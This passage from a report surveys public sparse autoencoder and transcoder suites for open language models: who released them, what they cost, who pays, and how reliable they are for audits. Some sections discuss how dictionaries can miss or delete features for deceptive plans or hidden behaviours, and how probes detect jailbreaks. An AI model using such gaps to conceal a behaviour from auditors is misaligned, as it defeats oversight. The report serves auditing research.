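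The same Fudan group, which publishes as OpenMOSS, later trained SAEs for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that the Chinese developer DeepSeek further trained to reason step by step. Neuronpedia's *DeepSeek-R1-Dist-Llama-8B* dates the release to February 2025. Some of the SAEs were trained only on reasoning text, and others on a mixture. One of the mixed SAEs, listed in Neuronpedia's *23-LLAMASCOPE-SLIMPJ-OPENR1-RES-32K*, has 32,768 features, and its file name indicates that it was trained on 400 million tokens of web text and 400 million of worked mathematics. The training texts again stopped at 1,024 tokens, which is a bigger drawback here because reasoning models often write much more than that before they answer.

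### EleutherAI's dictionaries and training library

EleutherAI has released several sets of dictionaries and the software for making more. It trained its sets for Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B on a public sample of about 8.5 billion tokens of web text.

Unlike the other Llama suites, the 3.1 set lets an auditor choose how many features to keep per token when running the dictionary. This is possible because EleutherAI trained it with a loss called MultiTopK, which rewards good reconstruction at more than one number of active features. Keeping fewer features makes the list quicker to read but more likely to leave something out. With the Qwen-Scope or Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries, changing the sparsity means switching to a separately trained dictionary whose features are numbered differently.

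EleutherAI's Llama 3 8B set is unfinished. According to its model card, only the layer 24 SAE finished training on all 8.5 billion tokens. The others are early checkpoints from a run that was still going, and the last upload came after 7,000 steps. An auditor who compared layer 24 with layer 12 could mistake a difference in training time for a difference in the model. The model card discloses this, but EleutherAI's skip transcoders for Llama 3.2 1B have no card, so a user has to work out from the accompanying paper how the team trained them.

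EleutherAI's library, sparsify, may be more useful to auditors than any one of these sets, because it works on any model in the standard Hugging Face format. Most SAE software runs the model once, saves its activations and trains on the saved copy. Sparsify instead computes the activations during training and then discards them, which saves a lot of storage. One layer of Llama 3 8B produces 4,096 numbers per token, so at two bytes per number, the activations for 8.5 billion tokens would fill about 70 terabytes. But anyone who wants to try a different setting has to run the whole model again.

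Sparsify can also continue training an existing dictionary on new text, so an auditor can adapt a public SAE to material such as medical records or legal correspondence. The features may change meaning during this training, so the old labels would need checking.

### Are transcoder features easier to understand?

The paper behind the skip transcoders is also the main evidence on whether transcoders or SAEs give clearer features. Paulo and colleagues trained both kinds on the MLPs of four small models, with the same text and the same number of active features. Their skip transcoder computes

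f(x) = W₂ TopK(W₁x + b₁) + W_skip x + b₂

where x is the MLP's input. W₂ and W_skip both start at zero and b₂ starts at the MLP's average output, so before training the transcoder always guesses the average. It learns the features and the linear shortcut together.

They had a language model sort snippets using the labels of about 500 features. Random guessing would score about 50 percent on this test. They also measured how much worse the model's predictions became with each dictionary in place. The results below are for 32 active features per token.

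| Model | Label accuracy, SAE | Label accuracy, skip transcoder | Rise in prediction loss, SAE | Rise in prediction loss, skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 70.2% | 80.9% | 1.10% | 0.73% |
| Pythia 410M | 72.7% | 83.8% | 0.49% | 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 71.7% | 79.4% | 1.50% | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 75.8% | 79.6% | 1.60% | 0.53% |

The skip transcoder did better on both measures in all four models, and two other ways of scoring the labels gave the same result. Its labels also stayed accurate down to weaker activations, where labels usually start to fail.

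On Pythia 160M, the plain transcoder, which lacks the shortcut, had a label accuracy of 78.7 percent, close to that of the skip version. But it raised the prediction loss by 1.23 percent, more than the SAE did. So most of the gain in clarity seems to come from the transcoder's target, and the better predictions from the shortcut.

These results are good evidence for choosing a skip transcoder over an SAE on the MLP's output, although the advantage in label accuracy was smallest on the largest model, at about four percentage points. The two kinds of dictionary scored about the same on two further tests, which measured how well a few features can classify text and how often one feature absorbs another. The results don't settle the choice most auditors face, because DeepMind recommends SAEs on the residual stream for finding behaviours, and Paulo and colleagues didn't score the labels of any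 of those. Paulo and colleagues still suggest that anyone training several dictionaries for one model should consider transcoders instead, since SAEs at neighbouring points in the residual stream learn much the same features.

### Goodfire's dictionaries for Llama

Goodfire covered much less of each model, but one of the models was much larger. Its *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*, from January 2025, describes one SAE at layer 19 of the 8B model and one at layer 50 of the 70B model. On average, 91 features are active per token in the first and 121 in the second. An auditor therefore has more features to check per token than Llama Scope's 50, and can't follow a concept from one layer to the next because each model has only one SAE.

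Both SAEs were trained on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations between people and chatbots. Goodfire had tried other data on the earlier Llama 3 8B. *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* reports that SAEs trained on web text found interesting features, but that these transferred less well to chat. The team guessed that this was because many of the features that shape a reply are active on the special markers between conversation turns, which web text lacks. Mixing chats with web text gave more varied features, but more of them were dead (they never activated), and the live ones seemed less suitable for steering.

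Goodfire intended its SAEs mainly for steering. It sold access to a service for turning features up and down, and it tested the SAEs partly by asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet to rate how well a steered model adopted behaviours such as talking like a pirate. In *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, McGrath, Balsam and colleagues (2024) steered the model towards pirate speech while it answered a question about the Andromeda galaxy. At a high steering strength, the rating was still high even though every factual statement in the answer was wrong. They also found that narrow, sparse dictionaries from the middle of a model are best for steering, but expected wider ones from other layers to be better for detection. Auditors mostly want to detect things, so a dictionary that is good for steering may not be the best one for an audit.

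### The features Goodfire removed

Before releasing the SAEs, Goodfire deleted the features it considered harmful. McGrath and colleagues report that the company removed about 30 percent of features for the 8B model and 3.5 percent for the 70B model. Both figures include dead features, so it isn't clear how many harmful features were removed.

According to McGrath and colleagues, most of the harmful features involved graphic descriptions of crimes, which the SAEs had learned from the chat data. Goodfire's safety statement more broadly lists dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviours. Catastrophic misuse wasn't the company's main worry. McGrath and colleagues thought the models weren't capable enough for the release of their SAEs to meaningfully affect risks such as biological weapons. The policy makes sense because Goodfire's customers could amplify any feature they liked.

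Missing features are a serious problem for auditors, because many audits look for what could fairly be called "malicious behaviours". If a model represents a plan to deceive the user and the matching feature is missing, the list of active features will show no sign of the plan.

The missing part of the activation ends up in the reconstruction error. In the worked example with ReLU, the squared error was 0.05. If someone deleted feature 5 from that dictionary, the error on the same activation would rise to 14.85, because the other features don't change to compensate. As a rough check, an auditor can compare the error on suspicious and ordinary prompts. If it is much higher on the suspicious ones, a feature may be missing. But unfamiliar text also raises the error, and the check doesn't identify what the missing feature represented.

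Safety researchers can email Goodfire to request the removed features, and the company decides case by case. That is better than no access, but it weakens one of the main advantages of a public dictionary, because an auditor with the full version can report a finding that others can't reproduce with the public file.

Goodfire originally offered the labels only through its own service, which it has since discontinued. Before the service ended, Neuronpedia's November 2025 newsletter, *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*, announced labels and example snippets for the larger model's SAE, the 70B one, along with a way to run text through the SAE online.

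### A 671-billion-parameter model

In 2025 Goodfire also trained two SAEs on DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters. Its *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* describes them as the first public SAEs for a model of that size. Both use activations from layer 37. Goodfire trained one on a general reasoning dataset that it made and published, and the other on mathematics.

Few independent researchers can run a model as large as R1, so Goodfire also published databases of the text that most strongly activates each feature. An auditor can use these to see what the dictionary contains without running the model, but still needs activations from the model to learn which features are active on a new prompt.

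In its first steering experiments on R1, Goodfire found two unexpected effects. R1 usually begins its reasoning by restating the user's request, and steering had no effect from the first word but worked when it started after that opening phrase. When Goodfire steered some features too strongly, R1 returned to its original behaviour before becoming incoherent, whereas in the other models Goodfire had steered, stronger steering just made the effect more extreme. An auditor who tried only one position and one strength could therefore wrongly conclude that a feature does nothing. Goodfire hadn't studied either effect systematically, so it isn't known how common they are.

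Goodfire first uploaded the wrong file for one SAE and replaced it with the right one on 17 April, according to its model card, *DeepSeek R1 SAE l37*. Anyone who downloaded that SAE earlier had the wrong dictionary. An audit report should therefore record the version of each file it relied on, as well as the name.

### Neuronpedia

These dictionaries come from many groups in different formats, and Neuronpedia brings a lot of them together. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created the site, and its code has been open source since March 2025. The site holds more than five terabytes of activations, labels and other data, and people can search over 50 million features and other directions.

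Each feature has its own page, which shows a label, the text snippets that activate the feature most strongly, and how often it is active. The page has a permanent link, so an auditor can cite a feature and readers can see the same evidence. The site also runs some of the models, so an auditor can paste in text and see which features it activates, or steer the model, without owning a GPU. Auditors can also do all of this from their own programs through an API, and anyone can download the underlying data in bulk.

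Neuronpedia may list a suite but host only part of it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (May 2026) announced pages for three of the Qwen-Scope models, covering one middle layer of each. For the other layers, an auditor has to download the files and work without ready-made pages.

Neuronpedia also accepts dictionaries from outside contributors, some of which fill gaps left by the models' developers. Alibaba published no transcoders for Qwen, but the OpenMOSS team published a set for Qwen3 1.7B. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) reports that the team combined these transcoders with dictionaries for attention. Graphs built from transcoders alone show what happens at each token but don't explain why information moves between tokens. With the added dictionaries, an auditor can also see which features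 caused the model to attend from one token to an earlier one.

### Dictionaries from individual researchers

Several of the newer models on the site have dictionaries because one person decided to train them. These dictionaries cover much less than the big suites do.

| Model | Trained by | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI) | Andy Arditi | 11, among others |
| Olmo 3 7B (Allen Institute for AI) | David Chanin | 16 |
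| Olmo 3 32B (Allen Institute for AI) | Bartosz Cywiński | 32 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, 8B, 14B and 32B (Alibaba) | Adam Karvonen | 14, 18, 20 and 32 respectively |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | David Chanin | 30 |

Chanin has also released SAEs for Qwen 3.5. He develops SAELens and works with Lin at Decode Research, which runs SAELens and Neuronpedia. Much of what outside groups release for recent models therefore depends on a few people.

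The contributions are still valuable. Karvonen's SAEs cover Qwen3 14B and 32B, which Qwen-Scope skips. Arditi's cover an OpenAI model for which OpenAI has released no comparable suite. The Allen Institute publishes the training data for its Olmo models, so an outsider can train a dictionary on the text the model learned from, or check whether a suspicious feature matches something in that text.

People don't always make these releases for audits. *A Bunch of Matryoshka SAEs*, which Neuronpedia lists under Chanin's name, began with computing time left over at the end of a training programme for AI safety researchers. It provides SAEs for every residual-stream layer of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 1B. According to the announcement, nobody had tuned the settings very carefully. Such SAEs are fine for exploring a model, but an auditor should measure their quality before relying on them.

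Google has published no suite for Gemma 4, so Chanin's SAEs, released in June 2026, are an obvious place for an auditor to start. Neuronpedia's *Gemma 4 SAEs* has pages for the features at layer 30 of the 31B model, but doesn't let visitors run their own text. The release also includes three SAEs for the base version of a smaller model, Gemma 4 E4B. *SAEs for google/gemma-4-E4B-it (layers 7 / 21 / 35)* reports that these failed completely when someone tried them on the instruct version. The share of variance explained was −1,008, −268 and −69 at the three layers. The first figure means that the error was about a thousand times as large as if the SAE had just output the average activation.

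He and colleagues found something very different on Llama 3.1 8B, where nearly all the base dictionaries worked on the instruct model. An auditor therefore can't assume that the Llama result holds for other models. To check, an auditor only needs to run some chats through the model and measure the error. Further training on the instruct model's activations repaired the three SAEs, bringing them up to between 0.81 and 0.87 with the same number of active features.

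### Does Meta still publish open weights?

Meta itself has released one set of dictionaries for Llama, the transcoders for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) used them in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, where they tried to detect faulty reasoning steps from a model's internals. They drew an attribution graph for each step and trained a classifier to tell the graphs of correct steps from those of incorrect ones. Circuit-tracer, the main free program for drawing such graphs, has been able to load Meta's transcoders since April 2026. Llama Scope's transcoders are for the base model, so Meta's are probably the better first choice for an auditor tracing computation in the chat version.

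All of these Llama models date from 2024, however, and Meta has moved on to a family called Muse. It launched the first, Muse Spark, as a closed model in April 2026, so nobody outside the company could have trained a dictionary for it. Fortune (2026) reported that outside developers could use the model only through a private preview for selected partners.

Meta partly reversed this in August, when it released Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence and promised to open a version of Muse Spark (Futurum, *Meta Reopens Its Models*). The open version of Muse Spark followed on 15 October and has 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time (CNA, *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*). Meta's strongest models, called Muse Wonder, remain available only through its own services (Arab 48, *ميتا تتيح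 "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي*, 2026).

Meta still publishes open weights, but not for its best models. The existing Llama dictionaries don't help with the new models. In November 2026, Neuronpedia listed no Muse models, and the newest Llama model it listed was 3.3.

Muse Glimmer would be a realistic target for outside groups. It is about the same size as the Gemma 4 model that Chanin covered and less than half the size of the larger Llama model that Goodfire covered. Muse Spark Open is much harder. Training a dictionary means running the model on a very large amount of text, and Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026) describes running it on two Mac Studio computers with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each. It is also a mixture-of-experts model, with 256 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer and eight active for any token. The closest precedent is Goodfire's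 work on DeepSeek R1, for which it trained SAEs on one layer.

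## What does a suite cost to train, and who pays?

Lieberum and colleagues write in their paper that DeepMind's Gemma Scope used over 20 percent as much compute as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. In the announcement, they put it at about 15 percent of the training compute of Gemma 2 9B. They also saved about 20 pebibytes (about 22,500 terabytes) of activations to disk. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues report storing about 110 petabytes of data and training over 1 trillion parameters.

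### From operations to dollars

The two compute figures for Gemma Scope, a fifth of GPT-3's training compute and 15 percent of Gemma 2 9B's, both come to about 6.5 × 10²² arithmetic operations. As a rule of thumb, training a model takes six operations per parameter per token. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, which comes to 3.15 × 10²³ operations, and a fifth of that is 6.3 × 10²². Gemma 2 9B has about 9.2 billion parameters and Google trained it on 8 trillion tokens, which comes to 4.4 × 10²³ operations, and 15 percent of that is 6.6 × 10²². The second calculation leaves out the work a larger model did to produce training targets for Gemma 2 9B.

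An Nvidia H100, a common data-centre GPU, can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and a well-tuned job might get half of that. At half the peak rate, the suite would take about 36,000 GPU-hours. At a rental price of $3 per GPU-hour, that would cost about $108,000. With prices from $2 to $4 and efficiency from 30 to 50 percent, the cost could be from about $70,000 to $240,000. DeepMind used its own chips, so its actual cost was different.

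The list of released dictionaries gives a rough check on the total. An SAE's encoder and decoder each have nM weights, where n is the length of the activation and M is the width, so training takes about

6 × 2nM = 12nM operations per token.

Training a dictionary with 131,000 features on 8 billion tokens from Gemma 2 9B, where n is 3,584, takes 4.5 × 10¹⁹ operations. Lieberum and colleagues processed a batch of 4,096 activations for a dictionary of this size in 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPU chips. At that speed, training one dictionary would take about a day. Training every dictionary on the list at five sparsity levels takes about 6 × 10²² operations, close to DeepMind's own figure. About half of this is for the 131,000-feature dictionaries on every layer of the 9B model. Another 30 percent or so is for the million-feature dictionaries, which exist at only six layers.

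The close match also suggests that DeepMind's figure covers little besides the dictionaries it released and excludes failed runs and earlier experiments. Neither figure includes salaries.

For anyone who rents storage, storing the activations may cost more than training. At an assumed $20 per terabyte per month, 20 pebibytes cost about $450,000 a month and 110 petabytes about $2.2 million. A company with its own drives pays much less and can delete the activations after training.

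Lieberum and colleagues at DeepMind calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once. At the rental prices assumed here, storage is more expensive. Activations from one site at one layer of Gemma 2 9B fill about 110 terabytes, which would cost $2,200 to store for a month. Running the model over the same text again would take about 80 H100-hours, or $250. Lieberum and colleagues noted that the numbers depend on the infrastructure, and an outside group should redo the calculation with its own prices before copying their setup.

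Gemma Scope 2 probably took several times as much compute as the first suite. The dictionaries with 262,000 features on every layer of the 27B base model together have nearly a trillion parameters. If each was trained on 8 billion tokens, as most of the first suite was, training these dictionaries alone took about 4.6 × 10²² operations. The token count is a guess, but the fivefold increase in storage also suggests a severalfold increase in compute.

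### What one dictionary costs

A single dictionary is far cheaper. Suppose an auditor wants one SAE with 65,536 features for a 70-billion-parameter model whose activations are 8,192 numbers long (Llama 3.3 70B fits this description), and trains it on 1 billion tokens. Training takes

12 × 8,192 × 65,536 ≈ 6.4 × 10⁹ operations per token.

The auditor also has to run the 70B model to get the activations. For each token, that takes about two operations per parameter, or 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations, which is 22 times as many as training the SAE takes. The estimates below assume the same GPU speed and price as before.

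| Step | Operations | H100-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train one SAE on 1 billion tokens | 6.4 × 10¹⁸ | 4 | $11 |
| Run the 70B model on 1 billion tokens | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 78 | $233 |
| Train SAEs for 80 layers, three sites and five sparsity levels (1,200 SAEs) | 7.7 × 10²¹ | 4,300 | $13,000 |
| Same, with twice the width and 8 billion tokens | 1.2 × 10²³ | 69,000 | $206,000 |

One dictionary costs about $245 to train, nearly all of it for running the model. The auditor could save over a third of that by reading activations at layer 50 and not running the 30 layers after it.

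For a suite, most of the cost comes from training the dictionaries. One pass through the model produces the activations for every layer and site, so the cost of running the model hardly grows as the suite gets bigger. But each combination of layer, site, width and sparsity level needs its own training run. The last row gives the rough cost of repeating the main part of Gemma Scope on a 70B model, excluding storage. Storing activations for 8 billion tokens from all 240 layer-and-site combinations would take about 31 petabytes, even at two bytes per number instead of the four that DeepMind used.

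The amount of training text affects the cost just as much. If Alibaba trained each of the 544 SAEs in Qwen-Scope on one pass through its sample of 0.5 billion tokens, the whole suite took about 8 × 10²⁰ operations, a little over 1 percent of Gemma Scope's compute. That would cost about $1,300. Alibaba hasn't published a figure to check this against.

### Why actual projects cost more

These estimates assume that the GPUs run at 50 percent efficiency and that every run succeeds. Smaller teams don't usually get close to that. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports training a cross-layer transcoder for Llama 3.2 1B on 300 million tokens in 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 GPU-hours. The method used above gives an estimate of about 20 GPU-hours. DeepMind reached 50 percent efficiency with its SAEs, but it had to build a system of data servers because a single SAE on Gemma 2 9B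 can read more than a gigabyte of activations per second.

Trying different settings adds to the cost. According to *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), training one transcoder usually took about three hours on an H200, a slightly newer GPU, but the training runs and sweeps at a single layer of Gemma 3 4B took about 300 hours. Once the settings were known, training five transcoders on all layers of the same model took about 140 hours in total.

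*How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) reports that training the transcoders for one project took about 800 hours on Nvidia B200 GPUs, including debugging. At an assumed $5 an hour, that is about $4,000. Anyone who downloads the finished transcoders avoids that expense and can reproduce the project's other experiments on a single workstation GPU.

Individuals can easily afford small projects. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) describes 16,384-feature crosscoders that compare versions of a model from different points in pretraining. Comparing two versions took about six hours on one A100, an older GPU, and comparing three took about twelve. Training SAEs for several layers can take multiple days, according to the same paper.

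### Why multi-layer dictionaries scale worse

Doubling the number of layers doubles the cost of a set of ordinary transcoders. The cost of a cross-layer transcoder grows faster because each layer needs a decoder for itself and for every later layer. For the 16-layer Llama model that Draye and colleagues used, a cross-layer transcoder has 16 encoders and 136 decoders, compared with 16 of each for ordinary transcoders, so it has almost five times as many weights. For an 80-layer model, it would have about 21 times as many.

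McDougall and colleagues' software reduces the computing by skipping the decoder weights of inactive features. Only a few features are active on any token, so the computing grows roughly in line with the number of layers. The software doesn't reduce the number of weights, which still have to fit in memory, so the team split them across many devices.

They also started from features that their single-layer dictionaries had already learned. They went through the layers in order, and each time they picked a feature, they excluded the most similar ones in later layers to avoid duplicates. This shortened the training, but they still describe multi-layer dictionaries as much more costly than single-layer ones. Draye and colleagues also cite the cost of training and analysing multi-layer dictionaries as a limitation.

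Storage is another problem, since a cross-layer transcoder needs activations from every layer at once. For their 1B model, Draye and colleagues compressed about 20 terabytes of activations to about 4. They measured an error of 12.5 percent in the stored activations from the compression.

### Labels and tests

The features in a new dictionary have no labels, and a suite can have tens of millions of them. In July 2024, EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with Meta's Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. The group's later paper, *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024), gives a lower figure of $200 per million features for writing the labels alone.

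Newer methods can cost much more because they use stronger models or do more work per feature. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) gives prices for two ordinary methods and one that writes labels in a structured language. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) uses GPT-5.2 and shows it 40 examples per feature. The agent in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) goes through four rounds of writing a label, testing it on new examples and revising it, which costs 34 times as much as asking once. The table scales these prices to a million features.

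| Source | Model that writes the labels | Cost per million features |
|---|---|---|
| Paulo and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B | $200 |
| *Semantic Regexes* | GPT-4o-mini | $170 to $210 |
| *Semantic Regexes* | GPT-4o | $2,800 to $3,500 |
| *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* | GPT-4o-mini, four rounds | $6,000 |
| *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* | GPT-5.2 | $23,500 |
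| *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* | Frontier models, four rounds | Under $130,000 |

Checking a label costs more than writing it. Paulo and colleagues estimated that testing labels against 100 text snippets each, with Llama 70B as the judge, would cost $588 per 100,000 features, about 29 times the price of writing them. At those rates, labeling the 30 million features in Gemma Scope's main release would cost about $6,000. Checking those labels would cost about $176,000, which is more than the central estimate for training the suite. These are 2024 prices, and cheaper models have since become better at this work.

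An auditor doesn't need to pay for all of that. Checking the ten features that a finding depends on would cost less than a dollar, even with a much better judge. Auditors can also label features only as they need them. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* counts 4,188 active features for a prompt on a Llama model, which would cost about $98 to label. Its method first finds the features that affect the answer, which leaves at most 100 to label, for $2.35. But labelling on demand only works if the auditor can run the model and find the features that matter. Someone browsing a suite for unexpected features needs every feature labelled.

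Cheap labelling also tends to miss rare features, because finding examples of them takes a lot of text. Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens through a Gemma 2 9B dictionary with 131,000 features. On average, 15 percent of the features at each layer never activated, so there was nothing to base a label on. When they used longer passages, the share fell to 5 percent.

Testing the dictionaries also takes GPU time. The evaluations in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* took roughly 230 H200-hours, more than training the five transcoders on all layers. They also used 50,000 to 80,000 calls to Claude as a judge.

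### Hosting and upkeep

Putting files online is cheap. Storing the five terabytes of data on Neuronpedia would cost about $100 a month at the price assumed above. Letting visitors run a model is much more expensive, because a GPU has to be ready whenever someone visits. One H100 at $3 an hour costs about $26,000 a year. A 70B model at normal precision needs at least two H100s, so keeping it online would cost about $53,000 a year before paying anyone to maintain it. Over two years, that would be about as much as the estimated cost of computing for all of Gemma Scope.

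People also have to answer questions, replace faulty files and keep the software working as other libraries change. There are no published figures for what this costs, but one engineer's salary for a year could easily exceed the GPU bill for a suite. It is hard to get credit for this work, since it doesn't lead to a paper or a launch.

### Who pays, and why they might stop

Model developers have paid for the largest suites. Lieberum and colleagues wrote that DeepMind's aim with the first Gemma Scope was to make Gemma 2 "the best model family for open mechanistic interpretability research". DeepMind can also use what outside researchers learn about Gemma. McDougall and colleagues hoped that researchers would use Gemma Scope 2 to audit AI agents and to develop defences against problems such as jailbreaks. A developer can lose interest in funding suites when its research priorities change, as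 DeepMind's already have, or when it moves on to a new model family. It may also have little reason to help outsiders find embarrassing behaviour in its current products.

University groups publish dictionaries with their papers, and their money often comes from several sources. Draye and colleagues acknowledge the German research ministry, the Canadian government, the province of Ontario and the companies that sponsor Toronto's Vector Institute. They also thank three philanthropic funders: Schmidt Sciences, Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. These grants pay for research, and the students who trained the dictionaries usually need to start on the next paper once the first is out.

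Non-profits depend on grants too. Open Philanthropy helped fund the labelling work by Paulo and colleagues at EleutherAI, and CoreWeave, a company that rents out GPUs, provided computing. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, also helped fund the project by Draye and colleagues. If it changed its priorities, several of these groups could lose funding at the same time.

Individuals train suites in their spare time with leftover computing power, and they can stop for any reason. They also respond fastest to a new model, because they don't need anyone's approval.

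Startups hope to build a business on what they learn. Goodfire shows how that can work out for auditors.

### Goodfire's retired service

In September 2024, Goodfire opened a demo in which anyone could chat with Llama 3 8B and turn its features up or down. The company wanted people to try interpretability for themselves, and auditing was one of the uses it said it was excited about. It then launched Ember, a paid service for Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B that developers could call from their own programs. Goodfire listed Rakuten, Haize Labs and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, among the first users. It promised to publish the SAEs behind the service within weeks and released them in January 2025.

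In a February 2026 notice on its page about the first demo, Goodfire said that it had deprecated the demo and the API, but did not say why. A company may close a service because too few customers pay for it or because its engineers have more important work, and Goodfire had no obligation to keep this one running.

Auditors still have the two SAEs, which were already public files, but anyone who relied on Ember to run the 70B model now needs at least two large GPUs and some software, at an estimated $6 an hour. An audit of a few days would come to a few hundred dollars, plus setup time. Without Neuronpedia's replacement labels, auditors would also have lost the descriptions of the 70B model's features. An auditor who uses a hosted service should save the features, labels and activations behind each finding while the service is still available.

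### Are suites under-supplied?

Economists expect a good that anyone can use for free to be underproduced, because whoever pays for it gets only a small part of the benefit. Dictionary suites seem to fit this pattern. When Anthropic released its software for drawing attribution graphs, the graphs for Gemma used transcoders from Gemma Scope, according to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit-tracing tools*, and Decode Research connected the software to Neuronpedia. Google had paid for transcoders that helped a competitor's release, and presumably got only some goodwill and more research on Gemma in return.

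The training costs that Lieberum and colleagues saw as a barrier for outside researchers don't explain all the gaps. By the estimates above, the computing for a suite like Qwen-Scope costs about $1,300, or about $9,000 at the efficiency Draye and colleagues achieved. Many university groups could afford that. The lack of a full suite for Gemma 4 probably has more to do with staff time and interest than with the price of GPUs.

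The supply of dictionaries is also very uneven. Four organisations have published dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B, while Meta's newer Muse models have none on Neuronpedia. Researchers benefit more from working on a model that others already study, so they keep adding dictionaries for the same few models. They are also more likely to get a paper from training another dictionary than from checking the labels of an existing one. Any shortage is therefore probably worst for newer and larger models, and for testing and upkeep.

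A suite can save money if enough projects use it. If each project would otherwise spend $4,000 on its own transcoders, a suite that costs $108,000 to train breaks even after 27 projects. This assumes that the projects would have gone ahead without the suite, that it works as well for them as their own dictionaries would, and that dictionaries are worth having. If a cheaper method finds the same problems, it makes sense for funders to spend little on suites.

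Governments have started to pay for related work. The US National Science Foundation gave $9 million to the National Deep Inference Fabric, a project led by Northeastern University that runs large open models so that researchers elsewhere can read and change their activations. This helps with one of the costs that auditors took on when Goodfire closed its service. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended a research programme on interpretability, led by the defence research agency DARPA. The proposed programme is for new methods, and the plan doesn't set aside money to train, label and maintain dictionaries for each new open model.

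## Are the published dictionaries reliable enough to support an audit finding?

A published dictionary can help an auditor show that a model represents something, as long as the auditor confirms it in ways that don't depend on the dictionary's labels or scores. Many labels are wrong, and the usual benchmark scores are a weaker guide to quality than they appear. A dictionary is much weaker evidence that something is absent, because dictionaries leave features out and a second training run would have found partly different ones.

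### What a dictionary leaves out

Every dictionary fails to reproduce part of the activation, and sparser ones usually miss more. In *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 4,096 features on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Their standard SAE missed 46 percent of the variance with 20 active features per token and 30 percent with 160. Wider dictionaries should do better than these narrow ones. But McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that SAEs completely miss some features that wider SAEs capture, and they list measuring how much this matters as an open problem.

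The information missing from a dictionary's reconstruction can include what an auditor is looking for. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published experiments on detecting harmful requests to the instruct version of Gemma 2 9B. They trained one linear probe, a simple classifier that learns a single direction from labelled examples, on the model's activations and another on the Gemma Scope reconstruction of those activations. On familiar kinds of request, the second probe scored 0.002 lower, on a scale where 1 is perfect. On new kinds of request and new jailbreaks, it scored 0.048 lower. The reconstruction had lost some of the information that lets a probe work on unfamiliar prompts.

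Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that a dictionary has found the right features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this on artificial activations whose true features they knew. They generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and added about 20 of them together to make each activation. Some directions appeared in one activation out of 16, others in one out of about 300,000. They then trained SAEs with exactly 3,200 features and used cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) to check how many of the true directions each SAE had found.

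All four types of SAE explained about 71 percent of the variance. Three of them, including JumpReLU, which both Gemma suites use, found only 7 to 9 percent of the true directions. TopK, which Qwen-Scope uses, found 43 percent. The directions they found were almost all among the most common. These percentages don't carry over to Gemma or Qwen, because features in real activations, unlike those in this test, don't occur independently of each other. But the cause of the failure probably does carry over. A rare feature contributes little to the average error, so learning it does little to improve the result that training optimises. A behaviour that someone has hidden in a model is likely to be rare in the dictionary's training text, so the dictionary may miss it.

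The effect on a finding of absence is easy to calculate. Let p be the auditor's initial probability that the model has some hidden behaviour, and let c be the probability that the dictionary would show it if it were there. If the auditor finds nothing, the probability falls to

p′ = p(1 − c) / (1 − pc)

If p is 10 percent and c is 50 percent, the search lowers the probability only to 5.3 percent. To get it down to 1 percent, c would have to be 91 percent. Nobody has measured c for a public suite, and it would vary with the prompts.

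A feature can also seem absent when the dictionary has split it into several narrower features, or when the developer has deleted it, as Goodfire did with features it considered harmful. An auditor who finds nothing should report which dictionary and prompts the search covered, and shouldn't conclude that the model lacks the behaviour.

### Another training run finds other features

Training a dictionary starts from random numbers set by a seed. If SAEs recovered a fixed set of features from the model, the seed wouldn't matter much. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training SAEs on the same text in the same order and changing only the seed. They paired the features of two SAEs so that the pairs were as similar as possible. A feature counted as shared if both its encoder and decoder directions had a cosine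 similarity of at least 0.7 with those of its partner.

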